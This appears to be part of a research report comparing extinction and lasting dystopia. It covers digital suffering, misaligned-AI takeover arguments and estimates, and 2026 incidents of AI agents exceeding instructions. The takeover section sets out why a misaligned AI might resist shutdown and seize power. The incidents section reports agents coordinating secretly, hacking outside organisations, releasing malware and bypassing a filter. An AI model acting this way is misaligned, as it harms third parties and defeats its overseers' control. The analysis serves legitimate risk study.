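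How likely s-risks are depends greatly on the definition. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones. Only one being in 10 billion would be unhappy, but these would still outnumber all the people who have ever lived by about 100 trillion to one. 80,000 Hours' *‘S-risks’* considers some suffering on a very large scale quite plausible if the population becomes enormous, and guesses that futures worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. It also says that fewer than 50 people work on the subject, so nobody has examined that guess very closely. (How much weight such futures deserve is a separate, ethical question.)

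### Whether suffering will be cheap to avoid

Many optimists reply that these futures are unlikely because technology makes suffering easier to avoid. Most people dislike suffering at least a little, and even a slight preference against it will be enough once preventing it costs a rich society almost nothing. That preference may not even be necessary. Tractors replaced horses and machines replaced many forced labourers, which suggests that the most efficient methods tend not to involve suffering.

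Examples like the tractor replacing the horse are weaker evidence than they seem that efficiency would end the suffering of digital workers. Farmers bought tractors because a horse tires, eats when it is idle and can pull only so much. A horse that felt nothing would have had the same limits, and farmers would have replaced it just as fast. The suffering ended only as a side effect of replacing the animal's body. Digital minds would have no such bodies, so this reason for replacing them would not apply.

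Suffering would not help a program sort a list, and it may not help with much more complicated tasks either. But animals presumably evolved to feel pain because it helped them learn, and Baumann suggested that artificial learners might also need some negative signal. In *reinforcement learning*, a common way of training AI, a program receives a number as a reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, the program learns to prefer right answers. In a task of fixed length, its best strategy is the same if the scores are 3 and 1. Learning therefore does not require negative numbers, though this does not settle whether either program would feel anything.

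DiGiovanni allowed that it might be easy to design productive minds that suffer little, which would make an s-risk from digital labour unlikely. Some optimists go further and expect that people could make digital minds extremely happy at very little cost. But if painless designs are slightly less efficient, somebody has to choose them despite the lost efficiency.

Egg farming shows that not everyone pays that difference even when it is small. An American industry and university project found in 2015 that eggs from hens in open barns cost 36 per cent more to produce than eggs from caged hens. If a dozen caged eggs cost 80 cents to produce and a hen lays 25 dozen a year, keeping her in an open barn instead costs about 7 dollars more a year. The average American eats roughly as many eggs as one hen lays. Most Americans could afford the extra 7 dollars, yet more than half the country's hens still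 lived in cages in 2025.

The example also gives the optimists some support. The share of American hens outside cages rose from a few per cent in the early 2000s to over 40 per cent in 2025, largely because campaigners pressed food companies and voters in several states banned cages. The European Union outlawed the barest cages in 2012. Many people who bought the cheapest eggs were willing to vote for higher prices as long as everyone had to pay them. Hens outside cages can still live in crowded sheds, and these changes did nothing for most chickens raised for meat, but the reforms show that modest concern can change an industry.

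That concern needs a way to take effect. Campaigners could film inside sheds and show the public what hens looked like, but a digital worker has no face to film, and its distress might leave no sign outside a data centre. Baumann (2017) also warned that a larger population could contain more suffering in total even if each member had a better life. If the share of miserable lives fell from one in ten to one in a thousand while the population grew a million-fold, there would be ten thousand times as many miserable lives.

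### Whether AI systems can suffer

As of 2026, nobody knows whether any AI system can suffer, and there is no accepted test. A system can suffer only if it has unpleasant experiences. It might have no experiences at all, or it might have experiences, such as seeing a colour, that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

Baumann reported that several leading theories of consciousness allow for artificial sentience in principle. *Global workspace theory* holds that a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many different processes, and a computer could presumably do something similar. He also listed *integrated information theory*, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of physical cause and effect within a system. But its main proponents think an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness whatever program it ran, even a perfect simulation of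 a human brain. On that view, Hanson's ems would work, talk and complain while feeling little or nothing, unless they ran on very different hardware.

People who think machines could be conscious often rely on a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your brain cells one at a time, until none are left, with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the cells did. Your behaviour never changes, and it is hard to name a point at which your experience would stop. This is a strong reason to take the possibility of machine consciousness seriously. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue can still answer that it would fade gradually while your behaviour stayed the same.

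Even if a copied brain would be conscious, current AI systems are not copied brains. In 2024, scientists published the most complete brain map so far of an adult animal with complex behaviour, a fruit fly with about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has around 600,000 times as many, and a map of a brain's connections is still far from a working emulation.

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023) listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness and looked for them in AI systems. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building one. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the first finding doesn't cover the newest systems, but the second still seems right.

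Asking AI systems whether they suffer does not help much. A language model learns from human writing about pain and joy, so it can describe suffering fluently whether or not it has ever suffered. Its makers can also train it to claim feelings or to deny them. Scientists can check whether an injured animal guards its wound or gives up food for a painkiller, and whether it has nerves like those that carry pain in people. None of these tests is easy to apply to a program.

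Expert opinion varies widely. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers how likely AI with subjective experience was to exist by certain dates. The median answers were 1 per cent by 2024, 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. These researchers were experts in building AI, not in consciousness, but consciousness researchers disagree at least as much.

If today's AI systems could suffer, there would already be enough of them to matter. Epoch AI's upper estimate is that 171 million copies of the most advanced systems are running at once, which is less than 1 per cent of the number of land animals on factory farms. The number of copies could grow much faster than the number of chickens, but the evidence that chickens suffer is far stronger than the evidence that AI systems do.

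A few developers have begun to act despite the uncertainty. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let some of them end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models could be harmed. This cost the company almost nothing. A precaution that made its models noticeably slower or more expensive than a competitor's would better test its commitment.

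## Takeover by a misaligned AI system

In every case so far, people held the power and decided what to do with workers, citizens or animals they no longer needed. A machine could one day hold that power. A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and in a *takeover* one or more such systems seize nearly all the power that people now have. Most of the case for expecting extinction depends on this possibility, because a human ruler would at least spare his own family and friends, and a machine would have no such ties.

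### From the wrong goals to extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they both work, sets out much the same reasoning more briefly. Both works are about *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at everything, including science, business and war.

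The argument starts with how engineers build an AI system, which is by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its behaviour scores well in training. They do not write its goals into it directly, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste led people to nourishing meals until they invented junk food. A system trained to be helpful might likewise acquire goals that lead to helpful behaviour in training but to different behaviour later, when it has more options.

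Companies also want AI that can finish long and difficult tasks, which requires working around obstacles. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that needs no feelings about winning to keep playing for a win whatever its opponent tries. A superintelligence would be less likely to achieve its goal, whatever that was, if people switched it off or retrained it, and more likely to achieve it if it had money, computers and influence. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. A system with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to resist its makers and gather power, and by assumption it would be better at both than they are.

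Once in control, a misaligned AI system would not need human labour, because it could build machines that did any job better. It would also have other uses for the things that keep people alive. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) gives two examples. The system could burn plants and animals as fuel, and if it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze. Soares also thought that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival, and that getting rid of people would be easier than guarding against this indefinitely.

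Burning the world's living things for fuel would save only about a week for an AI system that could already capture all the sunlight falling on land. Soares recalled that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he said he had not checked the figure for years. The figure is roughly right for land. The world's living things hold about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it on land, and burning them would release about as much energy as land receives from the sun in eight days.

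Heat from industry is a more plausible cause of death. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 trillion watts, about one six-thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. If an AI system used nuclear fuel or power from space and doubled this energy use every year, the heat would match the absorbed sunlight in about 13 years. Earth's average temperature would rise by more than 50°C. Everyone might die even if the system had no goal that concerned people.

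### Why they do not expect enslavement

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have no reason to put the survivors to work, as a human conqueror might. A central point of their *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, is that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. Crops turn at most about 1 per cent of sunlight into food, so feeding one person takes a field that receives at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels on the same field would generate about 2,000 watts of electricity, enough to run two powerful AI chips. A slave would have to be more useful than those two chips just to justify the land, and would also need water, a breathable atmosphere and guards. For the ruler, people would produce less than their upkeep requires, and removing them would free something valuable, as removing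 Native people did for settlers who wanted their land.

Deliberate cruelty would require the system to have goals about people in particular, which Yudkowsky and Soares think unlikely.

The argument that a misaligned AI system would have no use for people is weaker for the period just after a takeover. If the system seized power before it had enough robots, it would still need people to run power stations and make computer chips. It could threaten, deceive or pay them to do this work. This period might be brutal, but it would not amount to a long-term dystopia, because a system that was good at engineering would probably build machines to replace the workers within years or decades.

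### The cost of leaving people alive

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but that the chance was closer to 50 per cent than 99 per cent. He mainly objected that Soares had not discussed whether an AI system might care slightly about people. Christiano thought the outcome depended on this, because the system would gain so little by killing everyone.

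Christiano guessed that keeping Earth habitable would delay a system's expansion into space by about a month. Because the universe is expanding, some distant galaxies move out of reach every year. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the annual loss at about one part in five billion. A month's delay would therefore lose the system about one part in 60 billion of everything it could ever use. Christiano's own estimate was between a billionth and a trillionth.

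Keeping people alive would take so small a share of an AI system's resources that even a very weak preference for doing so would be enough to save them. For comparison, a trillionth of the world's yearly income is about 100 dollars, and people spend far more than that protecting rare species and respecting gods they do not believe in. Christiano thought there were many ways a system could come to give a little weight to the civilisation that had created it, and he knew of no convincing account of AI psychology that ruled this out.

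However, a very weak preference against people would be just as decisive, and Christiano thought three other causes of death were more likely than pure indifference. Weak AI systems might kill many people to win a conflict or carry out a threat. A system might have goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning Earth into a data centre or expanding without delay. He considered war between AI systems the most likely cause. Suppose two rivals each double their industry every month, and one falls three days behind because it avoids poisoning the air. The other is then about 7 per cent larger, which could decide which of them survives, even though a three-day delay would otherwise matter very little in the long run.

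Soares answered that he had only meant to show what a completely indifferent system would do. He doubted that AI systems would fight long wars over resources, because he expected one of them to gain a decisive lead quickly. He also thought that making a system care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it became more capable, was almost as hard as making it fully share human values. He thought a system was moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected such a system to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he would not count as survival.

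Other beings might also give an AI system a reason to spare people. It might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. Some theorists think it could even bargain with beings it never meets, if each side can predict what the other would do in return. This idea is known as *acausal trade*. In Christiano's version, people in another world who kept control of their AI could simulate AI systems that wrongly believed they had won, and reward the ones that were kind to the humans they had defeated. A system that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a small reason to be kind.

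Soares found some of this reasoning confused, but he agreed that a system might plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. These bargains are the most speculative part of the case for survival, since they depend on what aliens nobody has encountered would want. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a later discussion on the same forum, described the whole dispute as unresolved. Both sides largely accept that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, but they disagree about what future AI systems would want.

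### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that works on national security, began *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. One of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, summarised the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

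The researchers considered nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and they thought some people would survive even if all of them exploded. An engineered pandemic that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, enough to repopulate the world if they could find one another and grow food. Ordinary climate change would leave some regions habitable, so to overheat the planet, an AI system would have to produce huge quantities of much more powerful greenhouse gases. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer rated pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change.

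RAND also listed four things an AI system would have to do to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that could bring it about, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. The last condition is demanding because a global catastrophe would leave scattered survivors, and the system would have to find them without power stations or supply chains run by people. The researchers did not conclude that extinction was impossible, and Vermeer still favoured more work on safety.

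Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objected that an AI system firmly in control would have billions of years to kill everyone. It could order one part of the population to kill another, or trick a few people into making weapons. Past genocides show that rulers with simple technology can kill most of a population they control.

RAND's findings are good evidence that some people would probably survive the fighting during a takeover, but they say much less about what would happen afterwards. An AI system that had secured control could cause extinction without aiming for it if its factories made the planet uninhabitable, and robots could do the maintenance that people do now. This objection is also incomplete, because time would give a system the means to kill everyone but not a motive. Whether people survived that long would depend on how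 much the system valued their lives.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, combined these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He estimated that a takeover by misaligned AI systems would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and would on average kill about half of all living people. The table breaks this down by cause.

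| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider loss of life |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| A goal of killing people or drastically altering them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The figures for industry come from a few guesses. Greenblatt gave an 85 per cent chance that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He then allowed a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the systems might be impatient, might be racing one another, or might never get around to such a minor aim. Together these guesses give people about a 70 per cent chance of being spared. He raised that a little because the motive might be strong and some systems might not want to expand quickly. That left a 25 per cent chance of mass death from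 industry, and he thought everyone would die in somewhat more than half of those cases.

The other two causes add 9 percentage points, bringing the total chance of extinction to about 25 per cent. He expected about 35 per cent of people to die in the remaining 75 per cent of cases, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points to the average death toll.

This result depends almost entirely on the 85 per cent chance that an AI system would care at least slightly about people. A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, most of it from possible dealings with aliens. At 10 per cent, with the other assumptions unchanged, people would survive the industrial expansion in only about 8 per cent of takeovers.

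Greenblatt called his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. In a comment under Soares's post, he first put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about one in three, and later revised this to perhaps 20 per cent for the death of more than 99 per cent of people. He did not think the differences should change anyone's plans much, because a takeover would be a disaster even if nobody died.

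Greenblatt also defines death unusually broadly, to include changing people so much, without their informed consent, that they would consider it as bad as dying. If an AI system rewired everyone's brain so that they adored it, he would count them all as dead. Under this report's definitions they would be alive, and possibly living in a dystopia, so the chance of extinction in the ordinary sense is slightly lower than his figure.

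### Life as a remnant

Survivors of a takeover would live permanently under the power of machines. Whether this was a long-term dystopia would depend on how the machines treated them.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect no survivors, but their *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* considers what might happen if a superintelligence did care a little about people. They argue that its other preferences would distort that concern. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of parasites and mosquitoes that kill children, and similarly, a system that preserved humanity might edit people to suit its own tastes.

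Even an AI system that preferred free people to get what they want could satisfy that preference in many harmful ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might build a small world that satisfied people's spite as readily as their love, or hold them forever to the values of the 2020s. It might copy everyone's mind into a simulation and leave them alone there, allowing the first people who learned to control it to rule the rest until the stars burned out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these scenarios as illustrations and do not predict any of them.

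The simulated tyranny would clearly be a long-term dystopia. It would be unusual because humans would be the oppressors, inside a world that machines had given them. A small world full of cruelty would probably be a dystopia too. Other possibilities are harder to classify. For example, people who lived in comfort on a protected Earth, with no say over anything beyond it, would be in much the same position as Kaczynski's shepherded masses or the citizens of Kuwait.

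A system that aimed to keep people alive could also keep them comfortable with few extra resources, which gives some reason for hope. But it might not aim for them to live well. Greenblatt pointed out that a system with only a slight motive to keep people alive might destroy the oceans and the wildlife while keeping people in a shelter, or might scan their brains and keep them as digital copies. He guessed that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the system's resources, and keeping digital copies perhaps a trillionth. The form of survival that uses the fewest resources is therefore one in which people would have almost no control over their lives, like the digital workers Bostrom described.

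A bad arrangement would also be very hard to escape. Soares argued that leaving people alive would be dangerous for the AI because they might build a rival. Another participant in that discussion replied that even several superintelligent guards for each person would take trivial resources. If so, the survivors would have almost no chance of freeing themselves, and the guards would presumably prevent most of the wars and accidents that could wipe them out. Both *r* and *e* in the earlier calculation of persistence would then be close to zero, and the arrangement could last for millions of years.

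Whether extinction or dystopia is more likely after a takeover thus depends on how many of the survivors' futures would be bad enough to count as long-term dystopias, and nobody has good evidence about that share. On Greenblatt's figures, some people survive in three out of four takeovers, so dystopia would be more likely than extinction if more than a third of those futures were dystopian. If people died out in 95 per cent of takeovers, as Yudkowsky and Soares's position suggests, at most 5 per cent of takeovers could lead to dystopia.

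### Estimates of takeover, mass death and extinction

Published figures often combine extinction with other outcomes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicidal" for events that kill all or almost all people, so the term covers more than extinction. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* uses "disempowerment" mainly to mean either perpetual oppression or extinction, as its author explained in a discussion. A probability of disempowerment in this sense does not show whether oppression or extinction is more likely.

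Christiano's *My views on “doom”* (2023) distinguished more outcomes than most estimates do. He gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, 15 per cent by systems that people build and 7 per cent by later systems that AI builds. He also gave a 20 per cent chance that most people would die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* divides this into 11 percentage points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars.

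His broadest figure was a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in the same ten years. This included the 22 points for takeover, the 9 points for other deaths, and 15 points for failures such as collective madness, unwise commitments or a permanent dystopia. He did not estimate dystopia separately, and he warned that all the figures were rough guesses that changed from day to day. The estimates are more than three years old and predate most of the AI systems in use today.

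Other estimates from that period varied widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed figures from 2 per cent for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90 per cent for Yudkowsky, and noted that one of them was an answer to a somewhat different question. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as giving both a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years and a risk of more than 50 per cent for "the existential threat". Hinton's two figures may reflect different outcomes, different periods or a change of mind.

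Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. A different group estimated the chance that this would happen because people had lost control of AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second question covers fewer possibilities than the first, so its answer should have been lower. Many of the researchers had probably not thought about the subject for long. In a smaller survey that Severin Field published in 2025, only about a fifth of 111 AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, on which much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends.

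Professional forecasters have usually given much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists debated long-run risks with *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Extinction meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

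Three years later, the institute checked the forecasts that had come due and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This makes their low estimates of the danger less reassuring, though people can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right about its consequences. In the institute's survey of spring 2026, the median expert thought general-purpose AI that outperformed top professionals would arrive around 2050, if it arrived this century at all.

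| Source | Takeover | Death on a vast scale | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | 20% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI | No separate figure |
| Greenblatt, 2025, if a takeover happens | Assumed | About half of all people die on average | 25% |
| MIRI's research leaders, 2025, without strong government action | No separate figure | No separate figure | Over 90% |
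| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | No separate figure | 12% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | No separate figure | 2.1% chance of the same | 0.38% |

More recent statements have often been less specific. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go really badly with AI, but did not say how much of that was extinction. One expert surveyed in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thought it could be more likely than not that people would lose all power and go extinct. The people behind MIRI's figure of over 90 per cent have worked on the problem for two decades, but the institute is also campaigning for governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI defends the figure by arguing that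 most goals a superintelligence could have are incompatible with human life, so not knowing its goals is no reason to expect an even chance of survival. This is a fair point about goals picked at random, but companies do not pick them that way, and people disagree about how much training narrows the range.

Combining different people's guesses gives a rough comparison with lasting dystopia. Christiano's 22 per cent for takeover and Greenblatt's 25 per cent for extinction after a takeover give about a 5.5 per cent chance of extinction. If a tenth of the takeovers with survivors led to long-term dystopia, the chance of that outcome would be about 1.7 per cent. Adding Clare's estimate of about 0.3 per cent for permanent rule by people brings the total for dystopia to about 2 per cent. On these figures, extinction is nearly three times as likely as dystopia, and most of the dystopias are ruled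 by machines. The one-tenth figure is invented, and changing it would change the ratio.

### AI systems that broke their instructions in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 showed AI systems acting far outside what their developers intended. In July, OpenAI was testing how well AI *agents*, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could hack computer systems. It meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

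Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. One of the models released malicious software that ran on 15 systems. In September an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and said it would pause most work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

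The UK's AI Security Institute also tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, in a simulation with its hacking safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result does not suggest that more capable systems automatically behave better.

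These incidents support the early steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Training produced systems that pursued aims their makers had not chosen, and agents seeking information about a test treated another company's security as an obstacle. The incidents also show that developers can be slow to notice such behavior. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face on 11–13 July.

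The later steps of a takeover remain untested. None of these systems tried to take over a country, and all of them ran on computers that people controlled and could shut down. Hacking tests also encourage behaviour that would be rare in ordinary use. Most importantly, the incidents provide no evidence about how a system would treat people who could no longer stop it. An agent that breaks into a company to improve its score might place no value on human life, or it might value human life and see no conflict with hacking. The 2026 reports therefore do not settle the disagreement between Christiano and Soares about whether anyone would survive a takeover.

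## A world government set up to prevent extinction

A permanent tyranny could grow out of an attempt to prevent human extinction. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. Under the plan, an international authority would control uranium from the mine onwards, run every plant that could make material for a bomb, and send inspectors into any country. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no great power could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its own bombs.

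The Soviet Union replied five days later that the bombs had to be destroyed first, and insisted on keeping its veto. Stalin already had scientists working on a bomb, and he had reason to expect that the Americans and their allies would dominate the authority. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

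The Baruch Plan might have prevented the nuclear arms race. It would also have given one body control of the most destructive technology in the world and the right to enter and punish any country. An authority with enough power to prevent human extinction might also be able to suppress all resistance to its rule.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought people had avoided drawing one by luck. No ball can be put back, because people cannot uninvent a technology.

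His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot watch their citizens closely enough to prevent every crime that nearly everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few people, whom he called the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

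Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Both are far short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention could kill everyone.

Bostrom illustrated a black ball by supposing that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people would probably each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. A technology could also be a black ball if it gave powerful states a strong reason to strike first, if billions of people each did a little harm by using it, or if it caused a disaster nobody foresaw.

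An encyclopaedia entry on the *vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell expressing a similar worry in 1945. He told the House of Lords that making war rare was not enough, and that "great and serious war has got to be abolished". Russell had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, but in the late 1940s he argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war, if necessary, to make it accept international control of atomic weapons.

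### Engineered pathogens

Nuclear bombs are still hard to make, so an engineered disease is a more likely "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Unlike a bomb, a pathogen copies itself and spreads with the people it infects. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, then killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. Bostrom imagined a future in which five moderately skilled people could, after a year's work, release an agent that killed billions. He thought that if this became possible under present conditions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

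Suppose one person in a million would release such an agent, and one in a thousand has the skill to make it. If skill and motive are unrelated, about eight of the world's 8.2 billion people have both. The police would have to stop all eight, and a campaign that persuaded half of them to give up would still leave four.

Bostrom estimated that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause mass devastation, would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many willing attackers a future technology would need to cause devastation. The number could be anywhere from one to 100,000, a range of five orders of magnitude. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, halving the supply of attackers would prevent devastation in only about 6 per cent of cases, because a factor of two is about 0.3 orders of magnitude and 0.3 divided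 by 5 is 0.06.

The physicist Michael Nielsen calls a cheap and simple method that lets a small group do catastrophic damage a "recipe for ruin". His *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) argues that such recipes will probably be discovered one day, and sooner if AI greatly surpasses people at research. His example from biology is an experiment that accidentally made mousepox far deadlier to mice, which raised concern that a similar change could make smallpox worse. Nielsen admitted that his general prediction relies on intuition. He suspected that physicists and chemists find it more convincing than economists do because they have a better sense of what might be physically possible, although they often understand economics poorly.

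### Surveillance and global governance

Bostrom considered four ways of making a vulnerable world safe. Stopping all invention would be nearly impossible, and he thought success would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never progress further. Changing people's motives would not help much. He therefore concentrated on the other two, preventive policing and global governance.

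Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of preventive policing, the "high-tech panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software would analyse the recordings as they arrived and refer anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send a drone. If the tags cost 140 dollars per person a year, the system would cost about 1.1 trillion dollars a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

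Policing within each country is not enough if a single attack could kill billions, because the attacker could work in whichever country refused to watch its citizens. Some institution would have to make every country take part. Bostrom noted that, for this purpose, it need not be democratic or even legitimate, and that one superpower strong enough to impose such policing on every other country would be sufficient.

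Bostrom also thought that waiting for a clear threat might be dangerous, because a surveillance system would take years to build, while a new method of mass killing might spread within days of its discovery. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he warned that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who gained control of it. He added that a careful project begun in calm times might still reduce the risk of tyranny if the alternative was a worse project begun in a panic.

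Cheap means of mass killing are a serious problem for the claim that rulers will stop oppressing people once machines do the work. They increase the threat that free people pose (*f*), even to a ruler who wishes everyone well. In the ruler's comparison, with upkeep at 3, guarding at 2, support at 3 and no useful output, oppression becomes better than support once *f* exceeds 2. If AI reduces guarding to 0.5, that happens once *f* exceeds 0.5. The ruler would then have a lasting reason to keep people under control, even with nothing to extract from them and no taste for cruelty.

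Bostrom concluded that people have a reason to favour surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He did not conclude that anyone should build such a system. He deliberately said little about the drawbacks and left the overall judgement to others. He regarded the hypothesis as an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. He thought mass surveillance might be necessary if somebody discovered an easy way for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction, such as a pathogen that could kill billions in a single use. In a discussion of the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one commenter complained that critics frequently misread him on this subject.

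### Caplan's case against uniting

The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued that uniting the world against such threats could be more dangerous than the threats themselves. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he argued that totalitarianism ended in the Soviet Union and China because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. He did not think it had proved unworkable, since Stalin and Mao were perfectly secure while millions of their people starved. In his view, later leaders lost faith in it largely because they could see that people in free countries were richer and happier.

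A regime can protect its leaders' faith by cutting off contact with foreigners, but then it also stops learning from them. Caplan expected it to fall so far behind that its neighbours could eventually remove it at little risk. The leaders of a totalitarian world government would have no better-off foreigners to envy and no rivals to keep up with, so they could let science and the economy stagnate.

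Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make much difference, because past regimes had little trouble controlling their subjects. Doubters at the top of the ruling party ended totalitarian rule. If he is right, a world government would be a more dangerous way to prevent extinction than worldwide surveillance.

A unified world would also leave nowhere to escape to. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* emphasises that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Refuge mattered in several of the historical cases. Russian peasants moved to the Volga, and enslaved Americans fled north. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, workers with somewhere else to go suffer less coercion.

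North Korea's survival suggests that Caplan put too much weight on the effect of free neighbours. The country has fallen far behind South Korea, and its leaders know it, but nuclear weapons protect them from the removal he predicted. Free countries may make a tyranny less likely to last even if they cannot end it.

Caplan also gave a reason to doubt that a totalitarian world government would prevent extinction. People who live in fear do not report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. Such governments can be very effective against dangers they take seriously, as the speed of the Soviet bomb project showed, but they are more likely to overlook dangers.

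He estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
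| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

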